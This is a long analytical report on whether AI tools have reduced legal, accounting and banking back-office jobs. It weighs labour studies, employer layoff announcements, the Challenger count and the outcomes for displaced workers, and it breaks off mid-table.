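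The study used difference-in-differences, comparing how outcomes changed for chatbot users and non-users after November 2022. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but that gap already existed before ChatGPT was released. An analysis of 2024 data alone might have attributed it to AI.

After allowing for such differences, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used a chatbot every day and for those who said it saved them over an hour a day. Chatbot users did change occupation somewhat more often.

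The worker comparison misses anyone who had already lost a job in the 11 occupations, because the survey went only to people still working in them in mid-2024. The workplace comparison is more informative about displacement because it includes everyone who worked at a workplace before the chatbots arrived, even if they later left. Those workers' hours did not change differently between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, about 43% of the total, and those that did not. Total employment did not either, and the estimates again rule out effects above 2%.

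Denmark has seen the same fall in young workers' jobs as the United States in several exposed occupations, including the legal professions. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up about 8% of employment in the 11 occupations, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Comparing workplaces that encourage chatbot use with those that don't rules out a fall of more than about a third of a percentage point due to that encouragement. Even if every encouraging workplace had seen the largest fall the data allow, together they would account for only 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, which is less than a quarter of the decline.

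These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots were displacing many Danish workers by the end of 2024, but the comparison is less informative than the 2% limit suggests. In workplaces with no policy, training or official tool, 7% of workers used a chatbot daily, compared with 18% to 28% in workplaces that encouraged use, depending on what else the employer provided. The share of daily users therefore differed by only about 10 to 20 percentage points. If each daily user needed 10% fewer hours, total hours would differ by only 1% to 2%, which the study might not detect.

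The limit also applies to the 11 occupations combined. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings, employment or young workers' jobs for accountants, legal professionals and office clerks separately, but the margins of error are much wider, so the study could have missed a moderate loss of clerical jobs at adopting workplaces.

### US firms that spend heavily on AI

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, measured AI adoption by spending rather than by survey. They linked the AI spending of 21,559 US firms, taken from company card and bill payments handled by the finance company Ramp, to staff records from the data company Revelio Labs. After adopting AI, the firms that spent most on it grew their employment by roughly 10% and their entry-level staff by 12%. Firms that spent little showed no statistically significant change.

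PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* uses data from January 2021 to February 2026 and measures growth over the two years after adoption. In their first three months, heavy spenders averaged $33.67 per employee per month and light spenders $2.78. Even the heavy spenders therefore paid less per employee each month than a typical accountant earns in an hour. Most of these firms were buying subscriptions, not replacing departments with agents.

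Spending records are a better measure of AI adoption than asking managers whether they "use AI". But the growth that follows adoption may still have little to do with AI, because a firm that has just raised money or won a big contract is likely to hire people and buy software at the same time. The title of Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* describes the order of events and does not claim that AI caused the hiring. Ramp also does business with companies that buy software, so it has some interest in the finding that such companies thrive.

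The study also can't show what happened to back-office staff, because total headcount doesn't show the mix of jobs. The legal industry's figures have the same problem. The study's staff records come from public professional profiles, according to HRD's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*, and an invoice clerk is probably less likely than an engineer to keep a profile up to date.

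The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms buy AI mainly to cut staff. It would also fit the early history of cash machines, when branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Lower costs are likely to increase demand less in bookkeeping, because a business needs only one set of accounts.

Audit is the only part of the accounting industry with its own study. Fedyk and colleagues used employees' CVs to measure how much large audit firms had invested in AI before ChatGPT. Firms that invested more later employed fewer accountants, but the decline took several years to appear. The technology was different from today's language models, and firms chose how much to invest, so other differences between them could explain some of the decline. The delay is the most useful part of the finding because most studies of language models cover only two or three years and could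 miss a similar decline.

### Why the results differ

The American and Danish studies both find that total employment changed little and that young workers fared worse in jobs exposed to AI. They disagree about whether AI is responsible, and there are several possible explanations for the difference.

The Danish and American payroll results may differ partly because they cover different periods. The Danish data stop in December 2024, when most workers had chatbots that answered questions. The payroll data run 18 months longer, into the period when AI agents began to complete office tasks. Timing can't fully explain the difference, though, because the payroll data already showed a gap of 13 points by 2024. The country doesn't seem decisive either, since Danish employers can hire and dismiss almost as easily as American ones, and Danes use chatbots about as much.

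Which firms adopt AI matters more. If thriving firms adopt it first, comparing adopters with other firms will make AI look good for jobs, as may have happened in the Ramp data. If struggling firms adopt it to cut costs, the comparison will make AI look bad. Checking trends before adoption helps, and the Danish workplaces had followed similar paths before ChatGPT, but this check can't rule out that a firm's prospects changed just as it adopted AI.

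AI may reduce hiring at firms that don't use it. Suppose ten firms each employ 100 junior staff. One invests heavily in AI, wins customers from the others and grows its junior staff to 112. The other nine, which don't use AI, shrink to 87 each. Total junior employment falls from 1,000 to 895, a drop of more than 10%. AI caused the whole decline in this example, yet comparing adopters with non-adopters would make it look as if AI creates jobs. In law, this kind of effect would occur if clients left expensive firms for cheaper ones that use AI.

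Expectations about AI could also reduce hiring, even without any change in customers. Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that executives at US firms had seen little effect from AI on employment, but expected it to lower headcount by 1.2% over three years. A manager who expects to need fewer clerks in 2028 has a reason not to hire a 23-year-old today, even if the firm has not bought any AI tools. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest such hiring freezes as one possible cause of the Danish decline. The freezes would be an effect of AI only in the sense that beliefs about it caused them, and they would presumably reverse if the tools proved less useful than expected.

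Humlum and Vestergaard found few effects on non-adopters. The 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20%, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay. This is reassuring about people who have jobs but less so about hiring, because the survey would not have included someone who was never recruited.

Some losses may also fall outside company payrolls. A firm that replaces freelancers with AI keeps the same number of employees. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) cites research finding that demand on freelance markets for skills AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%. Contract document reviewers and self-employed bookkeepers are in a similar position, and neither the payroll study nor the Danish one would count most of them.

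Based on the evidence so far, AI is probably one cause of the weak hiring of young people in exposed office jobs, but how much it contributes is very uncertain. *What is really happening to jobs*, a brief from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, similarly concludes that AI has had a small effect on overall employment and may be partly responsible for the hard job market for new graduates.

### What a convincing test would look like

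The cleanest test would assign AI at random to employers instead of to individual workers. An accounting software company could switch on its AI features for a random half of its business customers. On average, both groups would have the same older software, interest rates and history of over-hiring, so none of these could explain a difference in staffing.

Such a trial would need to be large. Employment at individual workplaces jumps around for many reasons. In the Danish data, the unexplained change between late 2022 and late 2024 had a standard deviation of 0.56 on a logarithmic scale, which means that a workplace shrinking by 40% was not unusual. If bookkeeping teams vary that much, the standard formula for sample size gives

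workplaces per group = 15.7 × 0.56² / 0.05² ≈ 2,000

for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference in staff. That is 4,000 workplaces in all. The 79 firms in Choi and Xie's field data, split into two groups, could reliably detect only a fall of about 30%. Larger employers with steadier staffing would reduce the number needed.

An experiment that withheld AI from a control group would have to run for years. About 9% of bookkeeping clerks leave the occupation each year, so employers with AI that dismissed nobody and left one vacancy in five unfilled would shrink their staff by less than 2% a year. Their staffing would take about three years to fall 5% below the control group's. A vendor is unlikely to withhold a popular feature for that long, and customers in the control group could buy a rival's tool. A more practical design would offer free setup and training to a random group, much as the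 legal-aid study randomly offered support, and measure the effect of the resulting increase in use.

The researchers would need to measure hours of bookkeeping work from every source, including contractors, outside accounting firms and staff abroad. Otherwise, a firm that replaced its outsourced bookkeeping with AI would show no change, and one that sent work to Manila during the trial would appear to have automated it. They would also need to record hiring, resignations and dismissals separately, by age, because the payroll study suggests that the effect would appear first as reduced hiring.

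Randomising which firms get the tool would still miss the effect on their competitors. Researchers could capture it by randomising whole towns or regions instead, then counting all the bookkeepers in each, including those at firms that never used the tool. Many small businesses use a local bookkeeper, so this would work better for bookkeeping than for corporate law, where clients and firms are spread across the country.

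Without an experiment, the most promising step would be to link payroll records to AI spending. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not do this because ADP had removed the firms' identities. A researcher with linked data could compare bookkeeping clerks at firms that began paying for AI accounting tools with clerks at similar firms that began a year or two later, after checking that both groups were on the same trend beforehand. This may not be possible for long, because the Atlanta Fed puts the share of US firms already using AI at 78%, and once nearly every firm uses it, few will be left for comparison.

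## Judging announcements of job cuts at law firms and banks

Studies of what causes job cuts cover thousands of employers, so they can't show what happened at any particular one. To find that out, most people rely on the employer's announcement, usually through a news story that links the cuts to AI. Most recent announcements at law firms and banks concern roughly a tenth of the support staff, and the employer usually names at least one cause besides AI. None of them shows how many people's work AI has taken over.

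### Six questions

Suppose a London law firm with 500 support staff says it will cut 50 jobs as it adopts AI. The headlines report a 10% cut. But the firm is moving 20 of those jobs to its office in Poland and creating 20 new ones in data and technology. It ends up with 490 support staff in total, 2% fewer than before, and AI has taken over the work of at most 30 people.

1. Has the employer cut the jobs, or only planned to? In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their headcount over the next year. A year later, 14% reported that it had, according to Mawson (2026), in *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs*.
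2. Is the number gross or net? A gross figure counts the posts that go. A net figure subtracts the posts the employer adds elsewhere.
3. What share of which group does it affect? A tenth of the London support staff may be a hundredth of the whole firm.
4. Does the employer name other causes?
5. Is the work moving to another country or to a supplier? In June 2026 British American Tobacco announced an AI-driven overhaul that would eliminate 5,500 jobs and outsource another 3,500. Someone will still be doing the work of those 3,500.
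6. Did the employer later reverse the decision?

### Law firms

In autumn 2025 Clifford Chance, one of the largest London law firms, told 550 staff in finance, HR and technology that it proposed to make 50 of them (9%) redundant and change the jobs of another 35, according to Legal IT Insider's *Clifford Chance to cut around 10% of business services roles in London*. The firm said the changes might also create new roles. Later news stories say that it "cut" 10% of these staff, but that figure seems to come from the proposal, not from a count of departures.

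City AM's *Clifford Chance AI-driven redundancies hit London business service roles* attributes the 50 job cuts to AI in its headline, but the article also cites lower demand for some business services and work being done in hubs such as Poland and India. Legal IT Insider adds a cheaper hub in Newcastle. Clifford Chance's revenue had grown 9% in its latest financial year, so an overall decline in business doesn't explain the cuts. Outsiders can't tell how many of the jobs would have gone without AI.

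Baker McKenzie's cuts, which became public in February 2026, are larger and less precisely known. RollOnFriday (2026), a legal news site, reported that the firm wanted to make fewer than 10% of its business services staff redundant worldwide, and put this at 600 to 1,000 people. Those figures are 10% of 6,000 and 10,000, so the range probably reflects uncertainty about the size of the workforce. If so, both figures are upper limits. *How Much Can AI Be Blamed for Law Firm Layoffs?* (Harroff, 2026) reports that the firm had laid off hundreds by March.

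Baker McKenzie's spokesperson mentioned AI alongside general efficiencies and investment in the roles that best serve clients. RollOnFriday's sources said the cuts also reached the firm's offshore centres. Those centres should have been growing if the firm were mainly moving work abroad, so relocation is a less likely explanation here than at Clifford Chance. AI and ordinary cost-cutting both remain possible explanations.

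Most of these jobs are in marketing, HR, finance and secretarial work. Two other cases involve paralegals, whose work is closer to document review, which AI does well. Freshfields cited AI when it laid off paralegals at its legal support hub in Manchester in September 2025, according to Global Legal Post's *Baker McKenzie cites AI as it prepares to cut business services roles*. This is the clearest link between AI and legal back-office job losses at any of these firms, because the employer named AI as a cause and the layoffs took place. But neither Global Legal Post nor RollOnFriday reports how many paralegals lost their jobs or how large the team was.

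Irwin Mitchell cut all its litigation paralegals in November 2025, according to RollOnFriday, which gives no reason for the cut. The only connection to AI is that RollOnFriday mentions the cut in a story about AI at another firm. Irwin Mitchell might have passed the work to junior lawyers or an outside supplier, so it would be a mistake to count this as an AI cut unless Irwin Mitchell says that AI was the reason.

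The cuts were also similar in size. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (BCLP) planned to cut 8% of its business services staff, Clifford Chance 9% and Baker McKenzie under 10%. *K&L Gates to axe 10% of support staff* (Winter, 2026) reports a similar cut at a fourth firm. If each firm had worked out task by task what AI could do, I would expect the shares to vary more. Shares this close to 10% look more like a budget target, or like firms following each other. Harroff reports that some recruiters expected Baker McKenzie's move to encourage others. Four firms is a small sample, though, and smaller cuts may not make the news.

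### Standard Chartered

Standard Chartered's plan is the largest of these cases and the most openly tied to automation. In a media release on 19 May 2026, the bank said it would cut corporate function roles by more than 15% by 2030, according to Human Resources Online's *Standard Chartered plans 15% cut to corporate functions roles*. The bank had 52,271 back-office employees at the end of 2025, and Retail Banker International calculates that the cut would remove over 7,800 jobs in areas such as risk management, compliance and human resources. The percentage applies only to the back office, not to all the bank's job roles, as the first line of the Retail Banker International article implies.

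A 15% cut over five years is about 3.2% a year. If the bank's support staff leave at the same rate as US bookkeeping clerks, about 9% a year, it could reach its target without layoffs by refilling about two in three vacancies. But the bank doesn't seem to expect departures alone to be enough, because its chief executive, Bill Winters, said affected staff would get retraining or a package to help them move on, and a spokesperson said the bank would not be able to reskill everyone.

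The 15% is a gross figure. The spokesperson said growth in client-facing work would partly offset the reductions, and the bank's financial targets suggest by how much. It aims to increase income by 5% to 7% a year from 2025 to 2028, or 16% to 23% in total, and income per employee by 20% by 2028. Total staff equals income divided by income per employee, so if both targets use the same measure of income, total staff would change by between −3.5% (1.158/1.20) and +2% (1.225/1.20). Thousands of back-office jobs could disappear while total headcount barely changes, as at JPMorgan.

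Winters was unusually direct about the cause, saying "We do have job role reductions in favour of the machines". He also said the reductions were not cost-cutting and that the bank was in some cases replacing "lower-value human capital" with investment. The bank's targets partly support him. It wants costs to fall from 63% of income to 57% by 2028. With income 16–23% higher, total costs would still rise by 5–11%. The bank plans to spend more overall, with less of it going on back-office staff.

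He said the cuts would also affect the bank's hubs in Bengaluru, Shenzhen and Warsaw. Banks usually move support work to places like these, so the plan is unlikely to be mostly disguised offshoring.

### Barclays

Barclays announced in October 2026 that this year's restructuring would remove about 5,000 jobs, or 5% of its workforce. According to the results speech that Mawson quotes, 1,000 of those jobs had already gone in the first half of the year, so about 4,000 were still to go.

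The bank expects the programme to produce more than £1.1 billion of gross savings in 2027, before subtracting cost increases such as pay rises, new hires and the new technology. If all of that came from the 5,000 jobs, each would save more than £220,000 a year, far more than a typical support worker costs. Either much of the saving must come from elsewhere, such as buildings, suppliers and old computer systems, or many of the jobs are very well paid.

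Barclays' finance director, Anna Cross, said around 60% of the restructuring actions related to support functions, including a reduction in software developers because AI makes them more productive. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) reports this as 60% of the 5,000 job cuts, which would be 3,000 jobs. But an "action" might close a team of five or 200, so 60% of actions need not be 60% of jobs. Some of the support jobs are also developers' jobs, so the number of clerks among the 5,000 could be quite small.

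Barclays' chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, said that "AI is the icing on the cake, not the cake". By the cake he meant standardised data, modern infrastructure and simpler processes. The bank's earlier cuts support this. Barclays also cut 5,000 jobs in 2023, and in February 2024 it announced plans to reduce its costs by £2 billion, as Fortune (2024) reported. Since it made the 2023 cuts when language models were barely in use, it probably didn't need them for all of the latest 5,000.

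Cross said that better technology for customers had reduced call-centre volumes by 10% in a year, and that changes to branch staffing had reduced employees per branch by about 10%. These figures are more informative than the headline number because they measure specific activities. But both concern customer service, and she did not credit AI specifically for either.

Some announcements contain no number, so nobody can add them to a count of job cuts. In October 2025, for example, Goldman Sachs warned of a limited reduction in roles and slower hiring as part of its AI programme.

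### Two reversals

The clearest reversal of an announced job cut was at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the workers choose whether to stay.

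The bank wrongly assumed that the calls its bot handled would reduce the number left for staff. A bot can answer 2,000 calls a week while staff get more calls than before, because total demand has grown or because customers call back after the bot fails to help them. The mistake became public only because a union contested the job cuts within weeks. If the staff had taken their redundancy pay, the bank might have hired replacements six months later, and nobody outside would have connected the hiring to the cuts.

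In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again. It kept the assistant, so the reversal was only partial. The 700 figure was an estimate of capacity freed, not of how many people the company would need to keep quality up.

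Both reversals are in customer service, where customers complain when quality drops. An employer that cut too many bookkeepers could take much longer to find out, because a wrong ledger entry may take months to surface.

### The Challenger count

The most quoted total comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US company that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work. Every month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by reason. By September 2026, employers had cited AI for 120,136 of the 573,195 cuts announced since January, or 21%, according to Mawson. By November, the share was still 21%, with employers citing AI for 142,393 cuts (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026) out of 692,510 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

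In 2025 employers cited AI for 54,836 cuts, or 4.5% of the total. AI's share has jumped since then partly because total cuts were 41% lower in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because the federal government had made huge cuts in early 2025. If the total had not fallen, AI's share would now be about 12%, which is still a large rise that needs explaining.

The count's main weakness is that the reason comes from the employer. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that it is not an independent measure of what drove each cut. The tables in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* show some further problems:

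- The cuts listed under each reason add up exactly to the total, so every cut appears under one reason only. Clifford Chance gave three reasons. In a count like this, its 50 jobs would all go under one of them or would have to be split somehow.
- International relocation accounts for 686 of the 529,914 cuts up to August, or about one in 800. Offshoring is surely more common than that. Employers either don't mention it or mention something else first.
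- Automation other than AI accounts for 1,353 cuts, against 116,175 for AI. Ordinary software hasn't stopped replacing clerical work, so employers are probably now calling some of it AI.
- Challenger records the announced figure even when the employer gives a range or spreads the cuts over several years. It counts hiring plans separately, so the total is gross.

Long-term plans also make the monthly figures volatile. Employers cited AI for 3,961 cuts in September, about 1,300 in October and 20,992 in November. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had more than any other state. Much of November's increase in cuts attributed to AI may therefore come from one plan that will take four years to carry out.

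The label "AI" also covers job cuts made to pay for AI. In April, when AI was the leading reason given for cuts, the firm's Andy Challenger said that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was taking the money for those roles (CME Group (2026)). A company that dismisses 100 people to pay for data centres has cut 100 jobs because of AI, but AI has not necessarily replaced any of those people. Layoffs.fyi, which tracks cuts at technology companies, explicitly includes cuts that fund AI investment. Gartner, a research company, uses a narrower definition and attributes less than 1% of job losses in 2025 to productivity gains from AI, according to Legal IT Insider.

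The count can also be too low. From January to August 2026, Challenger recorded no cuts by legal employers, although Chicago-based Baker McKenzie was laying off hundreds of people. Perhaps the firm never announced a US number, or Challenger filed the cuts under another industry. The count also leaves out vacancies that employers decide not to fill. The number of US bookkeeping clerks fell by about 82,000 in the latest year of data, more than all the cuts that employers in every industry blamed on AI in 2025.

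The 21% is nearly useless for judging legal and financial back offices, because it isn't broken down by occupation and most of the cuts are elsewhere. Technology companies alone announced 26% of all cuts up to November. Cuts by financial firms were 49% lower in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, while cuts at fintech companies quadrupled from a low base. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record, so the figures for finance may be different by next spring.

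### Do employers use AI as an excuse?

People who think companies exaggerate AI's role in job cuts argue that executives look better crediting AI with making the company more efficient than admitting they hired too many people. Cappelli, interviewed in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, says some of the talk is spin that investors want to hear. Zhao, also interviewed, says executives are under pressure to show that their AI spending is paying off, and that many layoffs move money between parts of a company instead of replacing anyone. When Barclays announced its cuts, the trade union Unite accused it of using technology as an "excuse" to discard its workforce.

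The labour statistics give some support to this view. Elena Magrini, an economist at the data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that companies are not replacing workers en masse in the data she sees. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are fears of AI taking jobs overblown?*, reports that the finance professor Tania Babina finds no systematic evidence that AI is taking jobs. But the Danish and American studies showed more mixed evidence on young workers, and a few back offices could be replacing workers even if there is no mass replacement nationally.

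Some employers, though, say plainly that they are replacing people, and it is not obvious why they would all be lying. The chief executives of the payments companies Block and Bolt have blamed AI for layoffs, and *Businesses cutting jobs for AI risk undermining future talent* (Martins, 2026) reports that businesses admit to using AI to help cut headcount. Andy Challenger noted in December that consumer goods companies and insurers, as well as technology companies, now cite AI and tie it to long-term plans for how they do the work (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

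Employers also have reasons to play AI down. Blaming AI for job cuts upsets the remaining staff, provokes unions and worries clients who don't want AI used on their work. Venkatakrishnan's "icing" remark might be accurate, or it might understate AI's role for these reasons. An employer that gives no reason, as in the reports on Irwin Mitchell, could be hiding an AI cut as easily as an ordinary one. So employers' incentives don't show whether AI caused the cuts, and they probably differ between a fintech trying to impress investors and a law firm trying to reassure clients.

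The excuse theory and the replacement theory can both be true of the same announcement. Suppose a bank would have cut 300 jobs anyway, and a new tool lets it cut 400. If it attributes all 400 cuts to AI, the explanation is true for only 100 of them. Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, takes a similar view of Barclays' 5,000 job cuts. He told Newsweek that AI is starting to influence employment decisions in banking, but that it would be wrong to attribute all the cuts to it.

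I suspect most of these announcements exaggerate AI's role, at least by the time they reach a headline, but few invent it. BCLP's cuts show how AI's role can be exaggerated as a story is retold. Legal IT Insider describes a modernisation programme that included spending on technology, while City AM says the firm gave AI as the reason. The most useful check is whether the employer names the work that changed. Commonwealth Bank did, so the union could show that the bank was wrong. If an employer names the process and says how much of it people did before and after, others can check the claim, whereas "new ways of working" is too vague to check.

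Some job cuts affect the people who build or use AI. In September 2026 KPMG's UK business cut 200 jobs, including some held by people working on AI, six months after putting nearly 600 at risk. It told staff it needed to "right-size" capacity, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG UK to cut another 200 jobs, including roles working on AI* (2026). A tally of AI-related cuts compiled from headlines might easily include these jobs.

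### The cases compared

| Employer | Planned or carried out | Gross or net | Share of group | Other causes named | Work moved | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford Chance | Proposed, autumn 2025 | Gross; new roles possible | 50 of 550 London support staff (9%) | Lower demand, cheaper hubs | Yes, to Poland and India | No sign |
| Baker McKenzie | Hundreds gone by March 2026 | Gross | Under 10% of support staff worldwide | Efficiency, investment in other roles | Unlikely; offshore centres also cut | No sign |
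| Freshfields | Carried out, September 2025 | Unknown | Unknown number of Manchester paralegals | None reported | Unknown | No sign |
| Irwin Mitchell | Carried out, November 2025 | Unknown | All litigation paralegals | No cause reported, including AI | Unknown | No sign |
| Standard Chartered | Planned, by 2030 | Gross; total staff may barely change | Over 15% of 52,271 support staff | Simpler operating model, other automation | Unlikely; Asian and Polish hubs also affected | No sign |
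| Barclays | 1,000 of 5,000 gone by mid-2026 | Unclear for jobs; savings are gross | 5% of all staff | Data, infrastructure, simpler processes | Unknown | No sign |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Announced, July 2025 | Gross | 45 customer service jobs | None | No sign | Yes, within weeks |

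## Finding out what happened to the workers

Researchers know much less about what happens to back-office workers than about how many there are. No published study seems to follow paralegals or bank operations staff after AI took over their work. The closest evidence covers US office workers who lost jobs for any reason, Danish workers who use chatbots, and call-centre staff in middle-income countries. It suggests that most people who lose office jobs find work again, often for less pay. Those who kept their jobs had seen almost no change in pay by the end of 2024.

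### Four groups and the records that could follow them

Suppose a finance department buys an AI tool and goes from ten bookkeepers to six. It dismisses one, moves two to customer service and doesn't replace one who retires. The six who stay do less data entry and more checking. A college leaver who would have replaced the retired bookkeeper isn't hired. The department has four fewer bookkeepers but has dismissed only one, and tracing each group takes a different kind of record.

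| Group | Records that could follow them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | Surveys of displaced workers, tax records, layoff notices | Rarely show whether AI was the reason |
| Moved by their employer | Company staff records, tax records that include occupation | Companies seldom publish outcomes |
| Still in a changed job | Worker surveys linked to pay records | Miss anyone who has already left |
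| Never hired | Education records linked to tax records | No dismissal marks the starting point |

Linked tax records are the best of these sources because they follow a person from one employer to the next and don't depend on anyone remembering what they earned. They don't show why someone left a job, so a researcher also needs to know which employers adopted AI. Online career profiles can track moves between countries, which tax records don't, but a person who is out of work may leave the old job listed for months. Public layoff notices give the employer and the number of jobs, but not what the workers did next.

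### US office workers who lost their jobs

The best American source is a survey the government runs every two years. The latest results, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), cover people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position. This definition of "displaced" is wider than the one used so far, since it includes a clerk whose employer went bankrupt. The main figures are for people who had held the job for at least three years, and show their situation in January 2026.

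| Job lost | Workers | Employed | Unemployed | Not looking for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 3,324,000 | 66.1% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Office and administrative support occupations | 316,000 | 63.9% | 29.5% | 6.7% |
| Finance and insurance industry | 229,000 | 57.9% | 27.1% | 15.0% |
| Professional and technical services industry | 389,000 | 59.4% | 31.0% | 9.6% |

Displaced office workers were about as likely as other displaced workers to have found a job. Their unemployment was much higher because few had stopped looking. A smaller share had found work in finance and in professional services, which include law and accounting firms. These industry figures cover all workers, from clerks to bank managers and engineers.

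These figures are imprecise. The survey covers about 60,000 households, so the estimate of 316,000 office workers probably comes from interviews with only 100 to 150 of them, which gives the 29.5% a margin of error of roughly six to eight points. The higher unemployment is probably real, but the differences in re-employment could be partly chance. Workers also had different amounts of time to find a new job before the survey, from three years for those dismissed in January 2023 to one month for those dismissed in December 2025. If office job losses came later than others, office workers would look worse off for that reason alone.

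Pay after re-employment has worsened. Of the people who went from one full-time job to another and reported their earnings, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the survey two years earlier. About 27% earned at least a fifth less. The 49% leaves out anyone still without work. Applied to all 1.6 million who had found full-time employee jobs, it comes to about 780,000 people, under a quarter of the 3.3 million who had lost jobs. (Some of the others had worked part-time before, or had become self-employed.)

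The survey can't attribute any of this to AI, because AI is not among the reasons it records. A clerk replaced by software would most likely answer "position or shift abolished", as would a clerk whose work was moved to Manila. That category accounts for 44% of the job losses. A question on whether software now does the work would make the survey far more useful, although workers may not always know the answer.

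Brookings points out that office work is spread fairly evenly across the country, so dismissed clerks may find openings nearby more easily than the factory workers in earlier studies of job loss. When Chinese imports hit American manufacturing, the losses fell heavily on particular towns. The Brookings analysis also lists the transition after job loss among the topics that researchers have explored least.

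### How long the losses last

Research on earlier technology gives an idea of how much displacement can hurt workers, and for how long. Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels used four decades of data on individuals to study this "scarring". They found that workers displaced by technology could spend most of a decade trying to recover their earnings, according to Fortune (2026). These workers also took about a month longer to find a new job, the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ reports.

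Mei and Rindels identified occupations that technology had overtaken since 1980, then followed workers from those occupations through the National Longitudinal Surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly over their lives. A typist whose employer went bankrupt would presumably count as displaced by technology under this method, so the estimate may include some people who lost jobs for other reasons. These occupations shrank over decades, but if AI shrinks several kinds of office work at once, a dismissed clerk will have fewer similar jobs to move to, and the lasting harm could be worse.

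In the Goldman Sachs analysis, recent graduates coped better than others with losing a job. This is consistent with the payroll evidence that young Americans have had the most trouble in exposed jobs, because young workers can recover from a job loss faster than 50-year-olds even if their generation finds it hard to get a first job.

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) followed Dutch workers whose employers had made a large investment in automation. According to a 2020 draft by Bessen and colleagues, the study linked firms' spending on automation between 2000 and 2016 to records of individual workers, and used the timing of the large, irregular investments to compare workers before and after. Automation made existing staff more likely to leave. Over five years, the average worker lost 9% of one year's earnings.

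That is a small loss for the average worker. Someone earning €40,000 a year would lose €3,600, or 1.8% of five years' pay. But the average includes workers who kept their jobs and lost nothing. If the whole loss fell on one worker in ten, each of them would lose 90% of a year's pay. The loss came mainly from fewer days worked, which suggests that long gaps between jobs mattered more than lower daily pay. It was larger for older workers and in smaller firms.

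It is unclear how well this applies to back-office AI. The study excluded financial firms and found no such losses when firms invested in computers. A chatbot subscription looks more like a computer purchase, while an agent that takes over invoice processing from start to finish looks more like the automation that harmed workers.

### Moved by the employer

JPMorgan is the most prominent employer to say that it moves affected staff to other jobs instead of dismissing them. At the February investor event, Dimon said "We already have huge redeployment plans for our people", according to Business Today. He also warned that, in the economy generally, replacement jobs could pay much less.

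There seem to be no published figures on how the people the bank moved have fared. Its operations staff shrank in 2025 while its client-facing staff grew, but this doesn't show that people moved from one to the other, since back-office employees might have left and the bank might have hired new bankers. To judge a redeployment plan, an outsider would need to know how many people received an offer, how many accepted it, what they then earned, and whether they were still at the bank a year or two later. Large employers could take all of this from their own payrolls, including Standard Chartered, which has promised retraining to some of its staff.

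Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workers who used chatbots changed occupation more than non-users after ChatGPT's release, though employers did not arrange most of these moves. By December 2024, users' work in their current occupation had increased by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, equivalent to an extra four in every 100 switching. The effect was clearest among IT support staff and, to some extent, office clerks. Accountants, who need years of formal education, showed no effect.

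The survey missed anyone who had already left clerical work, so this is evidence about people moving into it. Among people employed since before chatbots arrived, including those who later left their workplace, those whose workplace encouraged chatbot use were no more likely than the others to change occupation.

The earnings of chatbot users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danes who had jobs both before and after. Moving into better-paid occupations explains about three of those points. I would not credit the rest to chatbots, because most of the comparison group had stayed in the same occupation. People who change jobs by choice usually do so for better pay, unlike displaced clerks who take the first job available.

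### People who stay in a changed job

For most office workers, AI has so far meant different work at the same pay. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. About 18% of users whose employers actively promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8% of those whose employers did nothing. Reviewing AI output and handling ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks. But the workers with new tasks earned no more as a result, and 97.7% of all users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

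Two years is a short time for pay to adjust. Over a longer period, the effect on workers who remain may depend on which of their tasks the software automates. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) begins with two clerical occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Both involved a lot of routine work, such as recording transactions or compiling inventories, and most economic theories would predict similar effects on them.

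| US workers | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs, 2018 | 1.11 million (−32%) | 1.48 million (+175%) |
| Real hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
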